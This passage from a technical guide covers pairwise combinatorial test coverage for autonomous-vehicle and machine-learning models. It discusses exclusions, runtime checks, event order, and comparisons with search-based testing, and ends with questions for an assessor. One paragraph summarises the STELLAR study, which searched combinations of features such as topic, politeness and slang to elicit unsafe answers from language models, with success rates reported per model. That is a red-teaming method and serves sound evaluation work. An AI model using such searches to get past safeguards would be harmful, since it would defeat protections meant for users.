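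Failures reported from actual use are another source. Looking up their conditions in the table helps to narrow down what the tests missed:

| Result of the lookup | Possible explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| The combination is excluded | a wrong exclusion, or use outside the ODD | check the reason for the rule and whether the vehicle should have noticed |
| The combination is allowed but no test case has it | an interaction of three or more conditions | recreate it and change one condition at a time |
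| A matching test case passed | an unlisted parameter, variation inside a value, the order of events or chance | compare the failed scene with the test images |

One failure in a matching case does not prove that the table is incomplete, since a case that passed its test can still have a small failure rate. Several failures that share an unlisted condition are much stronger evidence that it is.

### Wrong exclusions

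A wrong exclusion is just as invisible to the score. The doubtful Bosch rule that wet and icy roads always reflect is an example.

Testers can look for counterexamples in data selected without applying the exclusions. One correctly labelled photograph of a wet road without a reflection disproves the rule. Finding none is weaker evidence, because if such roads occurred in one encounter in 10,000, a set of 3,000 encounters would have a 74% chance of containing none. It therefore makes sense to test a few excluded combinations deliberately, starting with those excluded by the rules that remove the most combinations and have the least support.

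An exclusion that rests on a proof can still be wrong if the proof's assumptions don't hold. The altitude limit of Stefani and colleagues, for example, assumes that the other aircraft flies level. If that aircraft climbed or descended, the limit would exclude some dangerous encounters. An assessor should therefore check a rule's assumptions as well as its derivation.

### Checks during operation

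A vehicle can also compare its current conditions with the table while driving. If it recognises an excluded or out-of-ODD condition, it can slow down or hand over control, and record the event for the testers. This requires extra sensors and computing, and false alarms make the system less useful.

Raising an alarm whenever the vehicle meets an untested combination does not work well with the nine-case table. A check for untested pairs would never raise an alarm inside the ODD, because the table contains every pair. A check for untested triples would raise one in 72 of the 81 combinations, since each of those contains at least one untested triple. If all combinations were equally common, the alarm would be on 89% of the time.

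A practical check has to be more selective. It could react only to triples in the mixed-strength group, or to combinations in which earlier tests showed a small safety margin. Lanus and Freeman suggest using experiments before deployment to find which features matter, so that the monitor has fewer to track. They propose monitoring as a use of combinatorial coverage, which teams have so far applied mainly before deployment. They also note that early coverage measures record only whether a combination occurred, although a trained model's behaviour also depends on how often the combination occurred in training.

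Checks based on the table cannot detect a parameter that is missing from it. The vehicle needs other signals for that, such as a disagreement between camera and lidar or an image unlike the training data. If the lidar repeatedly detects an obstacle that the camera misses, the vehicle can respond before anyone knows that the lens is dirty.

### The order of events

A test case lists conditions but not the order in which they occur. When a car drives out of bright sunlight into a dark tunnel, its camera may need a moment to adjust. Separate photographs of the sunny road and the tunnel would cover both lighting values without testing the change between them.

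One remedy is to add the earlier condition as a parameter. If light has the values day, dusk and night, "light ten seconds earlier" has the same three. The two parameters form nine pairs, six of which are changes in light. This fifth three-valued parameter makes the nine-case table too small, as explained in the section on generating test cases. The samples also have to be recordings or simulations instead of single images.

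Two tests can cover both orders of every pair of separate events. Suppose rain starts, street lamps switch on, a van blocks the view, a pedestrian steps out and the car brakes. These five events have 120 possible orders, but testing any one order and its reverse puts each event both before and after every other, provided both sequences are physically possible. The two tests do not cover every order of three events, and they do not check how the time between events affects the model. A pedestrian who appears half a second after the van may be harder to detect than one who appears after five seconds.

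Removing a parameter that represents the past can also hide failures. In the VerticalCAS study, Stefani and colleagues leave out the system's previous advice, although they explain that its purpose is to stop the advice from alternating. A test set could therefore contain every required encounter without testing whether the system tells the pilot to climb, then descend, then climb again.

Sim-ATAV deals with time by writing requirements in *signal temporal logic*, a formal language for stating when things must happen. One requirement, for comfort, is that the car must not brake hard for longer than a set time unless it predicts a collision, and must not release the brake three times in quick succession. A single image could not show a violation of either rule, because both concern braking over time.

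The framework can also search over movements. In one scene, the test car turned left while an oncoming car ran a red light. The search varied the cars' starting positions and speeds and the oncoming car's path, and found a violation after 58 simulations. The test car had estimated the other car's position incorrectly, so it predicted no collision and continued. An image test that checked only whether the detector had found the other car would have missed this failure. Someone has to write precise requirements for the search, and the simulator must model the sensors, the controller and the movement of everyone involved.

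### The model's internal representation

People divide the ODD into conditions such as rain and night, but a neural network may group images differently. Stefani and colleagues point out that clearly different inputs can have nearly the same internal representation, and similar inputs can have very different ones. The images for one test case might therefore all have similar representations, leaving images from the same case with different representations untested.

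A test can also visit the right region without exposing a fault. Stefani and colleagues compare this with Jeffrey Voas's model of software faults, in which a test exposes a fault only if it runs the faulty code, the fault disturbs the program's state, and the disturbance reaches the output. Covering a combination of conditions corresponds only to running the code. Stefani and colleagues suggest planting faults to find out whether the tests would expose them, but leave this for future work.

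A team with access to the network can group the images of a test case by the network's internal representation of them and test more images from small or isolated groups. Someone then has to look at the images in each group and work out what they have in common. If they all show wet roads under neon signs, for example, the team may have found a new parameter. Images with nothing recognisable in common are still useful as extra tests, but the team can't add them to the ODD description. The team has to repeat the grouping after retraining because the representation may change.

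### How pairwise sets compare with other methods

In *M3-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) ran every combination in a large test library, so they could count what smaller sets would have missed. Each test took a question about an image and damaged the image in one of five ways, such as blur, and the question in one of five ways, such as typing errors. Each kind of damage had four levels, so there were 20 × 20 = 400 combinations for each question.

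The two Qwen models in the study failed at least one test combining image and text damage on 26% and 29% of the questions for which they had passed every test with only the image or only the text damaged. They failed fewer than 0.6% of the individual combined tests on these questions, so an average over all combinations would have made them look almost perfect.

The pairwise sets treated the kind and level of image damage and the kind and level of text damage as four parameters. Covering all their pairs takes 25 tests. The table shows the share of the vulnerable questions that each method found with 25 tests:

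| Method | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 43% | 44% |
| Pairwise sets, average of 64 | 53% | 57% |
| Most severe damage first | 65% | 68% |
| Order learned from other models | 80% | 80% |

Pairwise sets did better than random selection but missed almost half of the vulnerable questions. Although all 64 sets were designed to cover every pair, the worst found 41% of the vulnerable questions for Qwen2.5-VL and the best found 61%. When a kind of damage left a short question unchanged, the study replaced the duplicate test with a severe one, which may have helped the pairwise sets slightly.

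Testing only the extremes was not enough either. Of the questions that also passed all 25 combinations at the highest levels, 14% for Qwen2.5-VL and 11% for Qwen3-VL failed elsewhere in the library. One reason may be that higher levels did not simply add to the lower ones. For example, a typing error at level 3 could affect a different letter from one at level 4. Rain increases more regularly from one level to the next, but a team should still test some intermediate values.

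The learned order ranked combinations by how often they had made other models fail. It was effective but needed a complete set of earlier results, which took between 327,000 and 420,000 model calls. A team that already has such results can reuse them. The order's effectiveness is consistent with the PromptAttack finding that classifiers had different weak cases, because some kinds of damage may be difficult for most models, while an error such as confusing an orange minivan with a snowplough can be specific to one.

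When Wan and Wang reran the Qwen models' failures, about 90% occurred again. In a manual review of 71 recorded failures, 57 were valid, so grading errors may account for some of the rest.

*STELLAR* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026) compared a directed search with random selection and with sets based on 4-way combinations. The researchers tested language models on malicious requests and in-car assistants on requests for places to visit. Each test combined features such as topic, politeness, slang and missing words. The search began with 20 random combinations, kept those that produced the worst answers, exchanged features between them and changed some features at random.

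The search found more failures than either alternative for every model, averaging 2.5 times as many as the existing methods. In the safety tests, the 4-way sets and random selection gave largely similar results. Higher strength therefore does not guarantee finding more failures within a fixed time, even though it guarantees covering more combinations once the set is complete.

The methods that found more failures did not always find more kinds of failure. Sorokin and colleagues grouped similar failures and counted how many groups each method reached. In the safety tests of DeepSeek-V2-16B, which was easy to break, the search reached 79% of the groups, while random selection and the 4-way sets each reached 89%. On GPT-5-Chat, which was harder to break, the search reached 98% and the other two each reached 96%. The number of failed tests is therefore not a reliable measure of how many different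 weaknesses a model has.

A search can also exploit scoring errors. In the safety tests, the same language model guided the search and made the final judgement on whether each answer was unsafe. The model was good but not perfect at this, so the search may have favoured some harmless answers that the model misclassified as unsafe. A team should have people check a sample of the failures before using them to compare methods.

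Search also finds more failures than random testing for agents trained by trial and error. *DreamTest* (2026) used learned models to predict which situations would make an agent fail, then checked 50 of them in a simulator. Its best searches found on average 10.2 new failures in a parking task, 12.7 with a simulated humanoid and 7.7 with a small self-driving car. Random testing found fewer than one in the parking and driving tasks and at most four with the humanoid. In the driving task, when searches started from known failures, many of their tests repeated those failures.

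None of these results measures how many driving failures a pairwise set would miss, because the tasks and parameters are different. They do suggest combining a covering array, which tests every listed pair, with a search for failures near the weakest results and a random sample from actual use, which can reveal problems that both the table and the search score miss.

### Questions for an assessor

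A claim of 100% pairwise coverage is easy to check against a table but hard to interpret without the following information:

1. Did the model pass? Coverage counts the conditions tested, so a model that fails every test can still have 100% coverage. The claim needs a failure rate for each case and the number of independent samples behind it.
2. Which version of the model did the team test? Coverage stays the same after retraining, but the test results may not.
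3. How did the team choose the parameters? It should be able to show which ones it considered and rejected, and how it looked for ones it had overlooked.
4. Why is each exclusion justified? The answer should distinguish impossible combinations from those outside the ODD and those that are only rare. It should also say whether anyone looked for counterexamples.
5. What does each value include, and which part of it do the samples show? If all the rain is drizzle, the claim should say so.
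6. Who checked the labels? A pair that appears in only one image is covered only if that image really shows both conditions.
7. What is the 3-way coverage of the same test set? The team can calculate this without running any more tests. In the nine-case example, it is 33%.
8. Which parameters did the team test at higher strength, and why those? A group chosen by intuition needs some support from earlier failures or from knowledge of the sensor.
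9. Where did the team search beyond the table? It should report the starting cases, the number of simulations and the failures found. "No failures found" means little if the search was short or its score gave no useful direction.
10. Which changes over time did the tests include? Single images cannot show how the system handles a tunnel entrance or a pedestrian who disappears behind a van.
11. What happened in a sample of ordinary operation that the team collected without using the table? If the model failed there in conditions that had passed, the team should explain the difference.
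12. What will the team do after a failure in use? It should have a procedure for deciding whether to add a parameter, split a value, remove an exclusion or test a new combination, and for recalculating the coverage afterwards.
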